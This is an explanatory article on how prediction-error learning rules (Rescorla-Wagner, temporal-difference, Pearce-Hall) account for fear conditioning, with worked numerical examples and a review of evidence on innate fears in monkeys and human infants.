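# Reward Prediction Error, the Amygdala and the Learning of Fear: How Experience Refines Innate Fear Responses, and What That Suggests About Artificial Agents

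## Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning to predict and to act from signals of how good or bad outcomes are. Its central quantity in psychology, neuroscience and computer science is the prediction error, which is what an animal or a program received minus what it had predicted. The idea began in animal laboratories, entered learning algorithms in the 1980s and returned to biology in the 1990s with recordings from the midbrains of monkeys. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this history.

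Reinforcement learning might explain fear. A fear response is a measurable defensive behaviour or bodily change, such as freezing, escape or a faster heartbeat, whether or not the animal feels anything. Some of these responses are innate, meaning that the animal shows them to a stimulus it has never experienced together with harm. Experience adds others and can weaken or redirect the innate ones. Reinforcement learning is among the most popular frameworks for modelling how people learn about threats, according to the review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*. Whether it is also the right framework for innate fears is a separate question, because the brain might compute prediction errors without using them to reshape those fears. Even if the brain does both, it might not closely resemble an artificial agent that learns from a reward signal.

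Primary reward, reward function and value are easy to confuse. A primary reward is something an animal doesn't have to learn is good, such as a biscuit for a dog. Pain is the standard example of a primary punishment. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to events, and a dog is born with one under which fatty food is good and a trodden paw is bad. Value is the learned prediction of future reward and punishment. For example, the rattle of a biscuit tin is only a noise to a puppy on its first day in the house, but after a week of biscuits it brings the dog in from the garden, because the dog now predicts a biscuit when it hears the rattle.

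Suppose the family replaces the biscuits in the tin with screws. Over several days the value of the rattle falls, and the dog stays in the garden. The dog's reward function has not changed, and it would enjoy a biscuit dropped under the table as much as before. A dog that has just eaten may also ignore the rattle without having unlearned anything, because the reward from food depends on hunger. So a change in what an animal approaches or avoids does not by itself show that a value has changed.

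### Learning from cues and from actions

Ivan Pavlov showed that a dog comes to salivate at a neutral cue if food regularly follows it. In this kind of learning, called Pavlovian, the animal learns what follows a cue, whatever the animal does. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and proposed the law of effect, that animals repeat actions that led to pleasant outcomes and drop those that led to unpleasant ones. Learning what follows an action is called instrumental learning. In the standard eyeblink experiment, which *Novelty or Surprise?* uses as its example, a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye, and the animal begins to blink at the tone. To keep the learning purely Pavlovian, the experimenter must make sure that blinking doesn't affect whether the puff arrives. Outside the laboratory the two kinds of learning usually mix. They can also mix in an experiment, as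 when a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock and then learns that jumping over a barrier prevents the shock.

Fear conditioning is Pavlovian learning with a painful outcome. The experimenter pairs a neutral cue, often a tone or a light, with a mild electric shock until the cue alone evokes a fear response. In rodents, researchers usually measure freezing or how much the animal stops doing something else it wants to do. In people, they often measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Extinction is the decline of the response when the cue is repeated and no harm follows. Habituation is a decline through repetition alone and needs no earlier pairing. For example, a person who moves in beside a railway stops being startled by the trains, even though they were never paired with harm.

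The amygdala is a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe. Its basolateral part receives sensory input and stores learned links between cues and outcomes, while the central amygdala sends commands for fear responses to the brainstem and hypothalamus. This distinction comes mainly from animal studies and is slightly oversimplified. *The Human Centromedial Amygdala Contributes to Negative Prediction Error Signaling* describes the central part as also encoding how much a stimulus matters to the animal. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, project to the amygdala, the frontal cortex and the striatum. The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that is involved in both learning and action. Its lower portion includes the nucleus accumbens, which is the focus of much dopamine research.

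### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how the strength of a Pavlovian association changes from one trial to the next. For a single cue it comes to this:

V becomes V + α(r − V)

V is the value of the cue before the trial, r is the outcome of the trial, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that is added to V. If α were 1, the new value would equal the latest outcome regardless of earlier trials, and if α were near 0, the animal would hardly learn.

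Suppose a tone initially predicts nothing, so V is 0, a shock counts as r = −1, and α is 0.3. On the first trial the error is −1 − 0 = −1, and V moves by three tenths of that, to −0.30. On the second trial the animal partly expects something bad, so the error is −1 − (−0.30) = −0.70 and V falls to −0.51. On the third trial the error is −0.49 and V falls to −0.657. The steps get smaller (0.30, then 0.21, then 0.147) because each shock is less surprising than the last. In this rule, an innate fear would be a V that is below zero before any pairing.

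On the fourth trial, the experimenter sounds the tone but leaves out the shock, so r is 0. The error is 0 − (−0.657) = +0.657, and V rises to about −0.46.

That positive number is why people describe the absence of expected pain as a kind of reward. If another animal hears a bell of value 0 and then gets food worth +0.657, its error is also +0.657, and the bell's value rises by the same 0.197. The formula uses only the difference between outcome and prediction, so the absence of pain after a feared tone has the same effect on V as food after a neutral bell. The arithmetic also offers a reason why an animal would learn to avoid pain. When a rat jumps the barrier in time after a tone worth −0.657, the outcome is 0, which is better than predicted.

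The sign of the prediction error depends on how the modeller codes the outcome. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of shock learning in people, coded a shock as r = 1 and no shock as r = 0. On that scale V predicts shock, so omitting an expected shock gives a negative error and V falls. Coding a shock as r = −1 would reverse the signs but predict the same fear responses. Fear of a single cue therefore cannot show whether the brain handles omitted pain as it handles food. To find out, researchers need to look for a signal that responds to both pain and food, and see which way it moves when expected pain doesn't come.

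The modeller even decides what counts as one outcome. In *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning*, people learned about pain to the left or the right side of the body. One learning system in the study's model scored any pain as 1. The others scored pain as 1 only if it was on their own side, and scored pain on the opposite side as 0, the same as no pain.

The other problem concerns memory. If the experimenter keeps leaving out the shock, V climbs back towards zero, and under the rule the animal is then no different from one that was never shocked. But extinguished fear can return when time has passed, when the animal moves to a different place, or when a shock comes unexpectedly, as Papalini, Beckers and Vervliet note in *Dopamine* (2020). They describe a later version of the model that keeps the old link between cue and shock. In this version, the positive error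 from the shock's surprising absence builds a second link, between the cue and safety, which competes with the old one for control of behaviour. The return of fear supports the later version, in which extinction suppresses fear rather than erasing it as the original rule implies.

Both versions tie the amount of learning to the size of the error, which has had a practical consequence for exposure therapy, where a patient meets the feared thing under guidance and no harm follows. An older approach aimed to reduce fear during the session. Papalini and colleagues point out that, on the prediction-error view, the therapist should keep the patient's expectation of harm high until the harm fails to arrive, because a patient who no longer expects harm has little error left to learn from. This recommendation is inferred from theory, but they add that outcomes of exposure therapy do seem to improve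 more with strategies that maximise safety learning than with those that promote habituation.

### Blocking

An experiment at McMaster University in Canada did the most to end a simpler theory of learning. Early researchers had assumed something like this theory, in which animals link any two events that come close together in time and the link grows with each pairing. It would explain what has been described so far nearly as well. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the experiment, which used hungry rats that pressed a bar for food.

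While a rat was pressing, a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. A rat that has learned to fear the cue stops pressing. Kamin counted the presses during the cue and divided that number by the total for the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the rat pressed as often during the cue as before it, and a ratio near zero means it stopped almost completely.

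One group of rats received eight trials on which noise and light came on together and a shock followed. When Kamin then tested the light by itself, the median ratio was .05, which is about as much fear as the measure can show. A second group had the same eight trials, but only after sixteen trials in which the noise alone had preceded the shock. Their ratio to the light was .45. Rats that had heard the noise with shock twenty-four times and had never seen the light scored .44, so learning about the noise seems to have blocked the second group from learning anything about the light. Both figures fall a little short of .50 because a new light slightly reduces rats' pressing in any case.

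Kamin's rats noticed the added light, contrary to his first guess that the noise held their attention too strongly. Across 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first trial with the light added, before the shock on that trial could have had any effect. The ratio rose in 106 of the rats and fell in 17. Rats also learned about the light quickly when it signalled a change in the outcome. In one group, the noise had always ended in shock, but the noise and light together did not. On the second trial with both, these rats had a ratio of .31, while rats that heard the noise alone without shock were still at .02.

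The Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for all this because it defines the prediction as the sum of the values of every cue present. After long training, the noise has a value near −1. If the experimenter then adds a light of value 0, the sum is still −1, so the error is zero when the shock arrives and the light stays at 0 however many times the trial is repeated. If the noise training stops early, at the −0.657 of the earlier example, the two cues share the remaining error of −0.343, and the light ends at about −0.17. Kamin found partial blocking in this case. The rule also gives two of his other results, that blocking disappeared if he extinguished fear of the noise before introducing the light and that it remained if he extinguished that fear afterwards.

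It can also explain how a light protects the fear of a noise from extinction. When the noise and the light come together and no shock follows, the error is +1 and both cues gain value. The light's value rises above zero, making it a signal of safety. When it reaches +0.5, the noise has risen only to −0.5. The two values then sum to zero, so learning stops with half the fear of the noise remaining. Kamin's rats behaved much like this. After eight trials without shock, he played the noise alone. Rats that had heard it with the light showed a ratio of .17, compared with .33 for rats that had heard only the noise, so the light had preserved some of their fear of the noise.

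Rescorla and Wagner's rule came five years after these experiments and had to account for blocking, so blocking supports their formula less than a successful prediction would. It is still very strong evidence that learning depends on more than pairing, because both groups received the same number of pairings but learned different amounts.

Reward prediction errors cannot explain all learning. Changing the amount of the outcome undoes blocking, as we would expect if learning depended only on how good or bad the outcome was. But Dudhabhate and Costa report that changing the outcome's sensory properties can undo it too. Edward Tolman and others also found that what animals learned while exploring freely, without reward or punishment, could guide their behaviour later. In this case every r and V is zero, so the Rescorla-Wagner error is zero and the rule predicts no learning. Some prediction errors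 must therefore be about what comes next rather than how good it is.

### How the error moves from outcome to cue

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single unit and ignores the order of events within it, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning, which has been known since Pavlov. If a light regularly precedes a tone that already predicts food, animals start to respond to the light even though food never directly follows it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light should gain no value, because without food r = 0.

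In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, which applies the same kind of rule from moment to moment. The value of a moment is now the sum of all the reward expected from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The error at each step is

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and α times this error goes into V(now). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives on the very next step counts in full, a reward one step after that counts for nine tenths of its worth, and a reward one step later still for 0.81. What makes the rule useful is the middle term. The learner need not wait to find out how things end, because its prediction at the next moment already serves as news about its prediction at this one. The dog that hears the cupboard door creak before the tin rattles can learn from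 the rattle, before any biscuit appears.

In a two-step example, a tone sounds after long, irregular waits, and food arrives one step later with r = 1. Nothing warns of the tone, so we can take the value of the moment before it as zero throughout. When the tone sounds, there is no food yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × V(tone) − 0. When the food arrives, the trial ends and there is nothing left to predict, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(tone). With α = 0.3, the numbers are as follows.

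| Trial | Value of the tone before the trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the food comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

At first the food produces all of the prediction error. By the twentieth trial the tone produces nearly all of it and the food almost none. The food is as nourishing as before, but the animal has nothing more to learn from its arrival. The tone still produces an error because no earlier event predicts it. If a light is then added one step before the tone, the light's value will rise toward 0.9 and the error will move back to the light. This is second-order conditioning, and it follows from the same learning rule.

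If the experimenter withholds the food after the twentieth trial, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1, or −1, although nothing in the room has changed. Many dopamine neurons in monkeys have roughly this profile: their firing rises for surprising food, later rises for the cue and no longer for the food, and falls when the food fails to come. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this match in 1997, after more than a decade of recordings. If the outcome is a shock with r = −1, every sign in the table flips. After learning, the tone produces a negative error, the fully predicted shock produces hardly any error, and its omission produces an error of +1.

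The same error can train actions. A positive error just after an action means the action turned out better than the animal expected, and a learning system can make that action more likely next time. Programs built on this principle learned to play backgammon and chess at master level.

Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule it extends, temporal-difference learning reduces every outcome to a single number and learns only when that number differs from the prediction. It therefore explains what Tolman's animals learned while exploring no better than the Rescorla-Wagner rule does.

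### The size of the surprise

In both rules so far the learning rate α is a constant. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall thought that this was the mistake. On the view they put forward in 1980, an animal learns quickly about cues whose consequences have lately surprised it and slowly about cues that have become dependable. The surprise in question is the unsigned prediction error, which is the size of the mismatch and takes no account of whether things went better or worse. Present-day researchers often write the idea like this, as *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* does:

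new α = η|r − V| + (1 − η) × old α

The vertical bars denote the absolute value of the error. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest surprise gets relative to the cue's earlier history, and α is now called associability. Most current work puts this changing α into the Rescorla-Wagner rule, often with an extra scaling constant. The resulting hybrid model uses the signed error to set the direction of learning and the unsigned error to set its speed.

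Suppose a rat has received so many shocks after a tone that V is −1, and α has fallen to 0.1 because nothing about the tone has surprised the rat for a long time. This example sets η to 0.5 and omits the scaling constant. When the experimenter first withholds the shock, the error is +1, but α is still low, so V rises only to −0.9. The surprise also raises α to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. When the shock is withheld a second time, V therefore rises to about −0.4. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would have reached only −0.81. If the first surprise had instead been a shock twice as strong as usual, V would have fallen to −1.1, but α would still have risen to 0.55, because it depends on the size of the error and not its sign.

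Nicholas Mackintosh had argued that animals come to attend more to cues that predict reliably, which is almost the reverse of the proposal that surprise makes a cue worth attending to. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* still treats the two proposals as rivals. Blocking does not decide between them. Pearce and Hall (1980) observed that models of conditioning explain failures to learn in two ways. Either the shock loses its ability to produce learning once something predicts it, which was Kamin's own explanation, or the cue loses its ability to enter into new learning. Both explanations predict that the rat will ignore the added light.

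A person's skin conductance during a warning cue may reflect how unsure they are about the shock as well as V, the shock they predict. *Human Pavlovian fear conditioning conforms to probabilistic learning* replicated an earlier finding that, among models of the kind described here, associability follows the trial-by-trial response better than the predicted shock does. The model that did best in that study was of a different kind, and combined the expected shock with the person's uncertainty about it. An experimenter who treats skin conductance as a measure of V can therefore misjudge what the person has learned.

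Recordings from neurons can better distinguish between kinds of prediction error, provided that the experiment includes the right events. A neuron that carries a signed reward prediction error should fire more when an outcome is better than expected, less when it is worse, and at its usual rate when it is as expected. A neuron that carries an unsigned error should fire more whenever the outcome is better or worse than expected. A neuron could also carry a signed error on a scale of pain alone, where a shock counts as positive and food is not counted.

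| Event | Signed reward error | Unsigned error | Signed error for pain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected food | up | up | no change |
| Expected food fails to come | down | up | no change |
| Unexpected shock | down | up | up |
| Expected shock fails to come | up | up | down |
| Fully expected food or shock | no change | no change | no change |

The row that matters most for extinction, the omission of an expected shock, is also one of the least informative by itself. A neuron that fires more when the shock fails to come may be signaling that the outcome was better than expected, or only that it was surprising. Telling these apart requires recording the same neuron when expected food fails to come or when a shock arrives without warning, because both events are surprising but worse than expected. The last row is also needed, because a neuron that fires equally to every shock, expected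 or not, is responding to the shock itself and computes no error.

Timing also helps distinguish the two signals. A prediction error occurs at the outcome, or when a cue changes what the animal predicts, whereas associability should still be high when the cue next appears after a surprising trial. The two signals could therefore coexist in one brain, and Roesch, Esber and colleagues (2012) argued in *Surprise! Neural correlates of Pearce-Hall and Rescorla-Wagner coexist within the brain* that they do. The signals are harder to tell apart in brain scans, which average over very many cells. If half the cells in a region fire more for good surprises and the other half fire more for bad ones, the region as a whole can appear to carry an unsigned error even though no single cell does.

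## What it means for a fear to be innate, and which fears infants have

Researchers use the phrase "innate fear" for at least four different things. Only one of them closely matches an innate fear in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which is a negative value that a stimulus has before it is paired with any outcome.

An inborn response is a movement or bodily change that an animal doesn't have to learn, such as startling at a sudden noise or freezing. An experimenter could test whether freezing is inborn by raising a rat where it never sees another rat freeze, giving it a single shock, and checking whether it freezes as other rats do. The experiment wouldn't show what makes rats freeze in general, because a rat also freezes at a tone it has learned to fear.

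An inborn trigger is a stimulus that produces the response the first time an animal meets it. The usual example is a dark shape that grows overhead, as a swooping bird would, and sends a mouse running for shelter. To test for such a trigger, the experimenter must keep the animal away from the stimulus beforehand and then compare its response with its response to something equally new, since many animals are wary of anything new. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports a test of this kind, in which male mice were placed on a raised platform for the first time. The mice began to tremble noticeably when the platform was about 10 centimetres high, and their fear stopped increasing above 20 centimetres. In the dark, the platform's height did not affect their behaviour, so the trigger seems to be the sight of the drop. The rule describes this kind of innate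 fear as a value below zero.

An inborn bias makes some fears easier to learn than others. Two cues may both start at a value of zero, but the animal has a higher learning rate for one of them. The psychologist Martin Seligman called this idea preparedness and applied it to human phobias in 1971. To test for it, an experimenter takes animals that have met neither cue, pairs each cue with the same harm equally often, and compares how much fear each cue then produces. A good test also shows that the animals can learn about the less feared cue when it predicts something other than harm, because otherwise they may not have noticed it.

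A fear can also appear through maturation, as teeth do. The value of a stimulus would then fall as the animal grew, even though the animal had learned nothing about it. Older animals have usually had more experience too, so to separate maturation from learning, experimenters have to compare animals of the same age whose experience differs. If the fear appears at the same age in all of them, maturation is a good explanation.

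Whether an infant has a fear at birth doesn't settle whether the fear is innate. Unlearned traits can appear after birth, as teeth do. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (Coss and Charles, 2021) reports that California ground squirrel pups recognised a caged gopher snake on the first day they used their eyes to find their way about. Learning can also begin before birth: newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, after months of hearing it in the womb.

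The earlier definition of an innate fear response, as one that requires no experience of harm, also needs an addition. An animal can learn to fear something by watching another animal react to it with fear, even if neither is harmed. Seeing another animal's fear must therefore count as a kind of harm, or these learned fears would be classed as innate.

### Fear responses and feelings

All these tests measure behaviour or bodily changes. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist whose work on rats helped establish the amygdala's role in fear conditioning, objects to calling these responses fear. He reserves the word for a conscious feeling, and argues that the circuits that detect a threat and make an animal freeze can do so without producing one. For example, people can sweat at a threatening picture that flashes by too quickly for them to report seeing it. LeDoux therefore prefers the term "threat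 conditioning". Other neuroscientists, including Michael Fanselow, reply that a single brain state produces both the feeling and the freezing, which would make freezing reasonable evidence of fear.

Neither a rat nor a six-month-old can report what it feels. The theory of prediction errors doesn't depend on such reports, because it concerns when an animal freezes, flees or hesitates. Their absence is a bigger problem for research on human infants, where psychologists have often inferred fear from much weaker evidence than freezing, such as a longer look or a slightly wider pupil.

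### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

People commonly fear snakes, spiders and heights but seldom fear hammers, guns or electrical outlets, which are at least as likely to have hurt them. Seligman proposed that natural selection had favoured ancestors who quickly learned to fear long-standing dangers. In early experiments, researchers paired pictures with shocks and measured skin conductance in adults. The response to snakes and spiders took longer to extinguish than the response to flowers and mushrooms, though some attempts to replicate this failed.

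Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, gave two reasons for doubting that this was preparedness. The change in skin conductance may reflect attention more than fear, and every adult has already heard bad things about snakes. Cook and Mineka could avoid both problems by using monkeys raised in a laboratory that had never encountered a snake.

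Most laboratory-reared monkeys are not very afraid of snakes. In 1980 Mineka, Keir and Price compared ten of them with ten wild-reared monkeys (abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*). Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only very mildly. In studies where laboratory-reared monkeys watched a frightened monkey with a snake, they quickly became afraid too, and in several of these studies they were still afraid three months later.

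Watching another monkey's terror seems to work much as a shock does in fear conditioning. Mineka and Cook found that all the observers were distressed the first time they saw it, and that the more fear the other monkey showed, the more the observer showed. Observers that couldn't see the snake soon got used to the other monkey's behaviour, but those that could see it stayed afraid in later sessions, probably because they had learned to fear the snake itself. A single session was enough for them to learn this fear.

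Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything in this way by showing them the same display of terror, seemingly directed at different objects. They filmed two frightened monkeys facing a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the footage to replace the snake with a smaller toy snake in one version and brightly coloured silk flowers in the other. Because both versions showed the same terror, any difference in what the observers learned had to come from the object.

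Each of the twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched only one version. There were twelve sessions, each with two tapes of about eight minutes. Every tape contained six one-minute scenes of terror, among short scenes in which the model calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Before and after the sessions, Cook and Mineka tested the observers by placing food on the far side of an open box that held a toy snake, flowers or a block. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of disturbance, such as grimacing, clutching the cage or retreating to the back of it.

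Before watching the tapes, both groups of monkeys reached quickly over every object. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched a terrified reaction to snakes took significantly longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and showed more disturbance. The monkeys that had watched a terrified reaction to flowers reached over flowers as quickly as before.

A second experiment, with twenty monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time every monkey saw both toys. Half saw models that were terrified of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and half saw the reverse. Only the monkeys that had seen terror at the crocodile became afraid, and only of the crocodile. This rules out the possibility that watching any kind of terror makes monkeys nervous about reptiles. If it did, the monkeys that saw terror at the rabbit should also have become afraid of the crocodile, since it appeared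 on the same tapes.

Faster learning alone doesn't easily explain how much more the monkeys came to fear snakes than flowers. In each of twelve sessions, the observers watched two tapes with six scenes of terror on each, or 144 scenes in all. If each scene counted as r = −1, and the learning rate for flowers was only 0.02, a fifteenth of the rate in the earlier examples, the value of the flowers would have reached about −0.95 by the end. It would have been −0.62 after four sessions, when snake fear in these experiments had usually stopped growing. So either monkeys hardly learn to fear flowers at all, or the scenes stopped distressing the observers before slow learning could have much effect. The second explanation is plausible, because the observers who couldn't see the snake soon stopped being distressed by the model's fear. In that case, a modest bias toward learning to fear snakes could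 produce an all-or-nothing result.

In a related experiment, Cook and Mineka used flowers and toy snakes on videotape as signals for food, and monkeys learned about equally fast from both. If snakes had a high learning rate whatever they predicted, the monkeys should have learned faster from the snakes. The learning rate seems to depend on the combination of cue and outcome, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not explain why.

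Seeing a companion stay calm around snakes can prevent or weaken a monkey's later fear of them. Mineka and Cook showed monkeys a calm companion with snakes before showing them a frightened one, and the monkeys learned less fear or none (described in *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*). Perhaps the calm companion made the snake a signal of safety, with a value above zero. On Pearce and Hall's theory, the monkeys may instead have stopped attending to snakes because nothing surprising ever followed them.

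These results are the best evidence for preparedness, but they do not show that monkeys lack an inborn trigger for snakes. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* treats snake fear in captive-bred monkeys as a standard example of innate fear, and reports using a model snake to provoke it in marmosets. Coss and Charles report that captive-born rhesus monkeys, the same species Cook and Mineka studied, gave vigorous alarm calls at a realistic model of an Indian python outside their enclosure. Smaller model snakes at the same site only made the monkeys stand up and look. Cook and Mineka used rubber snakes no longer than about a metre. Monkeys may therefore have an inborn trigger for something like a python, but only a readiness to learn to fear smaller snakes.

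The evolutionary explanation is also an inference. Cook and Mineka acknowledged little direct evidence that crocodiles had preyed on rhesus monkeys, and they suggested testing primates that evolved where no snakes hunted them. If preparedness evolved through encounters with predators, those species should learn to fear flowers and snakes equally well.

### Loud noises and Little Albert

Researchers cannot raise human infants in a laboratory, so evidence about them is weaker, but their reaction to loud noise is a clear case of an innate response. Newborns startle at a loud noise, often flinging out their arms, and may cry. They have had no obvious opportunity to learn that loud noises are dangerous, so both the response and its trigger are inborn. The response weakens if the noise is repeated.

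It is less clear whether the startle itself is fear. Adults startle at a popping balloon and then laugh, so the movement shows only that something sudden happened. The crying is better evidence that the baby found the noise unpleasant. The unpleasantness may be all that matters for learning, because an unpleasant noise can condition fear as a shock does.

In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner used a loud noise to teach a baby to fear a white rat. The baby, whom they called Albert, was about eleven months old and had earlier shown no fear of the rat. When he reached for it, they struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him. After seven pairings in two sessions a week apart, he cried and crawled away at the sight of the rat alone. He later also reacted to a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat.

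Watson and Rayner's famous demonstration is weak evidence that infants can acquire fears by conditioning. They tested only one baby, Albert, and did not compare him with a baby who heard the noise without the rat. They relied on their own descriptions of how he behaved. When his reaction to the rat faded, they paired it with the noise again, and they also paired the rabbit and the dog with the noise, so it is hard to say how far the original fear had spread. Albert also became calm when he sucked his thumb, so they had to take it out of his mouth to get a reaction. The conclusion is probably right, but the support for it comes mainly from better experiments since then.

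### Heights

Fear of heights long looked like the best human example of an innate fear. The evidence came from the visual cliff, a large table with a transparent surface. A tiled pattern lies directly beneath the surface on one side and about four feet below it on the other, so the baby sees an apparent drop but cannot fall. Crawling babies tend to refuse to cross the deep side even when their mothers call them. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, who invented the visual cliff, concluded that babies avoid drops as soon as they are old enough to be tested.

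But a baby has to crawl to take the test, and so has already had some practice. Mothers report that new crawlers would go straight over the edge of a bed or staircase if no one stopped them, and that this changes within two to four weeks. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews laboratory evidence consistent with these reports. Babies who have just learned to crawl head directly across the deep side, and with more practice they avoid it. When an experimenter lowers them towards the deep side, their hearts at first slow down, which is usually a sign of interest, and only later speed up.

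Neither gaining depth perception nor falling explains why babies start to avoid drops. Six-month-olds who can't crawl can already see the difference between the shallow and deep sides, because they stretch out their hands to land when someone lowers them towards the shallow side but not the deep side. They still land happily on their bellies on the deep side. Anderson and colleagues also found little or no relation between how often babies have fallen and how much they avoid drops.

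Their own explanation involves balance. When a baby crawls forward, the surfaces at the edges of its view stream backwards, and with practice the baby comes to rely on this motion to stay steady. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the motion almost disappears. In their view, heights are unsettling because the baby's inner ear and muscles still register movement while its eyes register hardly any.

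To test it, researchers gave babies who couldn't yet crawl a motorised cart that they steered with a joystick. The training took 15 days, according to LiveScience's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. Afterwards, these babies' hearts sped up more over the deep side than over the shallow side, and the difference was greater than in untrained babies. The trained babies also swayed more when the side walls of a small room moved around them, which shows how much they relied on their peripheral vision. The babies who swayed more also had stronger heart responses to the drop. The two groups were of similar age, so age alone cannot explain the difference between them. A few babies showed signs of wariness before they had moved about by themselves, so crawling is usually how babies become wary of heights, but perhaps not the only way.

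Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University who studies how infants learn to move, accepts that experience matters but denies that babies learn fear. She, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argued in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* that psychologists had confused avoidance with fear. In their view, babies learn what their own bodies can do, and they decline to crawl over a large drop for the same reason an adult doesn't try to step across a wide river. In The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), Adolph argued that a baby who feared heights would fear them in any posture. Instead, babies go through a separate learning curve for sitting, crawling, moving along furniture and walking.

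An experiment at her university supports this. According to the Society for Research in Child Development, researchers tested about 50 infants on a real drop that they could adjust up to 90 centimetres, with no glass over it and an experimenter ready to catch them. Twelve-month-olds who had crawled for a long time avoided drops that were too high for them, but those who had just begun to walk did not, although they had learned about drops as crawlers.

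Fear of heights in general should have survived the change from crawling to walking, so this result counts heavily against it. The cart experiment is harder for Adolph to explain. Those babies had learned to steer a cart, yet the training carried over to a different situation, changing how their hearts reacted when an adult lowered them. But a faster heartbeat is poor evidence of fear. One objection in *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019), a review of research on infants' supposed early fears, is that babies often smile while their hearts speed up (Child & Family Blog, *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, 2020). Babies at the edge of a drop mostly look neutral or pleased, and they explore it with their hands and feet. They don't become more upset when the fall would be longer.

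A mother's expression can affect whether a baby crosses an apparent drop. In one experiment, twelve-month-olds faced an apparent drop of 30 centimetres while their mothers stood on the far side and looked either happy or afraid. Seventy-four per cent crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. *Decisions at the Brink*, which criticises the experiment, notes that the researchers chose this depth because babies hesitated at it. The experiment cannot explain how avoidance begins, because babies start to use their mothers' expressions to guide them well after they start to avoid drops. But it does suggest how babies could later learn to fear heights from other people's fear.

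### Strangers

Wariness of strangers appears at about eight months on average and increases over the rest of the first year, according to *The Infant Version of the Laboratory Temperament Assessment Battery (Lab-TAB)*. Babies differ a good deal in when it appears and how strong it becomes. It seems to result from maturation, because it appears at a typical age in babies whom no stranger has hurt.

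An average age of onset is weak evidence, though, because eight-month-old babies have also had similar experiences. Most have spent their lives with a few familiar people, and many are starting to crawl. A baby must also learn who is familiar before it can recognize a stranger. Separating maturation from experience would require an experiment in which some babies meet many more people than others from birth, and this would be difficult to run.

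LoBue and Adolph doubt that babies' typical reaction to strangers is fear at all. Babies often smile at them and offer them toys. They react better at home or near a parent, and worse when the stranger comes up fast and tries to pick them up. Even when a stranger picked up babies who were sitting alone on the floor, 40 per cent kept smiling or stayed neutral. Psychologists have sometimes counted a serious expression or a pause in play as fear, but both are just as consistent with curiosity.

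This shows that strangers are not a simple trigger like a loud noise, but LoBue and Adolph's conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. If 40 per cent of the babies were neutral or smiling, up to 60 per cent reacted badly. Being alone and in a stranger's arms may frighten them, and the unfamiliar face may be only part of the cause. A fear can also depend on context and still be innate, as when a mouse runs from a shadow only if it has somewhere to run.

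### Snakes and spiders

From about five months, infants look at pictures of snakes and spiders sooner or for longer than at pictures of harmless things. They may also connect these animals with other people's fear. In one experiment, infants looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice, but only if the snakes were moving. A similar experiment with frightened faces found an effect only in girls.

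Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, looked for a physical reaction in six-month-olds by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal as well as in dim light. Sixteen infants in Sweden saw eight photographs each of spiders, flowers, snakes and fish, for five seconds at a time. The researchers matched each spider with a flower and each snake with a fish for colour, size and brightness. The parents wore blacked-out glasses so that they couldn't react to the pictures.

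| Comparison | Pupil widening for the supposed threat | Pupil widening for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Spiders and flowers, same infants | 0.14 mm | 0.03 mm |
| Snakes and fish, same infants | 0.16 mm | 0.16 mm |
| Snakes and fish, separate infants | 0.29 mm | 0.17 mm |

Pupil size differed clearly in the spider comparison but not in the snake comparison. Hoehl and colleagues suspected that arousal from the snakes had carried over to the fish, which looked similar and were shown between them. They ran a second study with 32 new infants, half of whom saw only snakes and half only fish. This time pupils widened more for snakes than for fish, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

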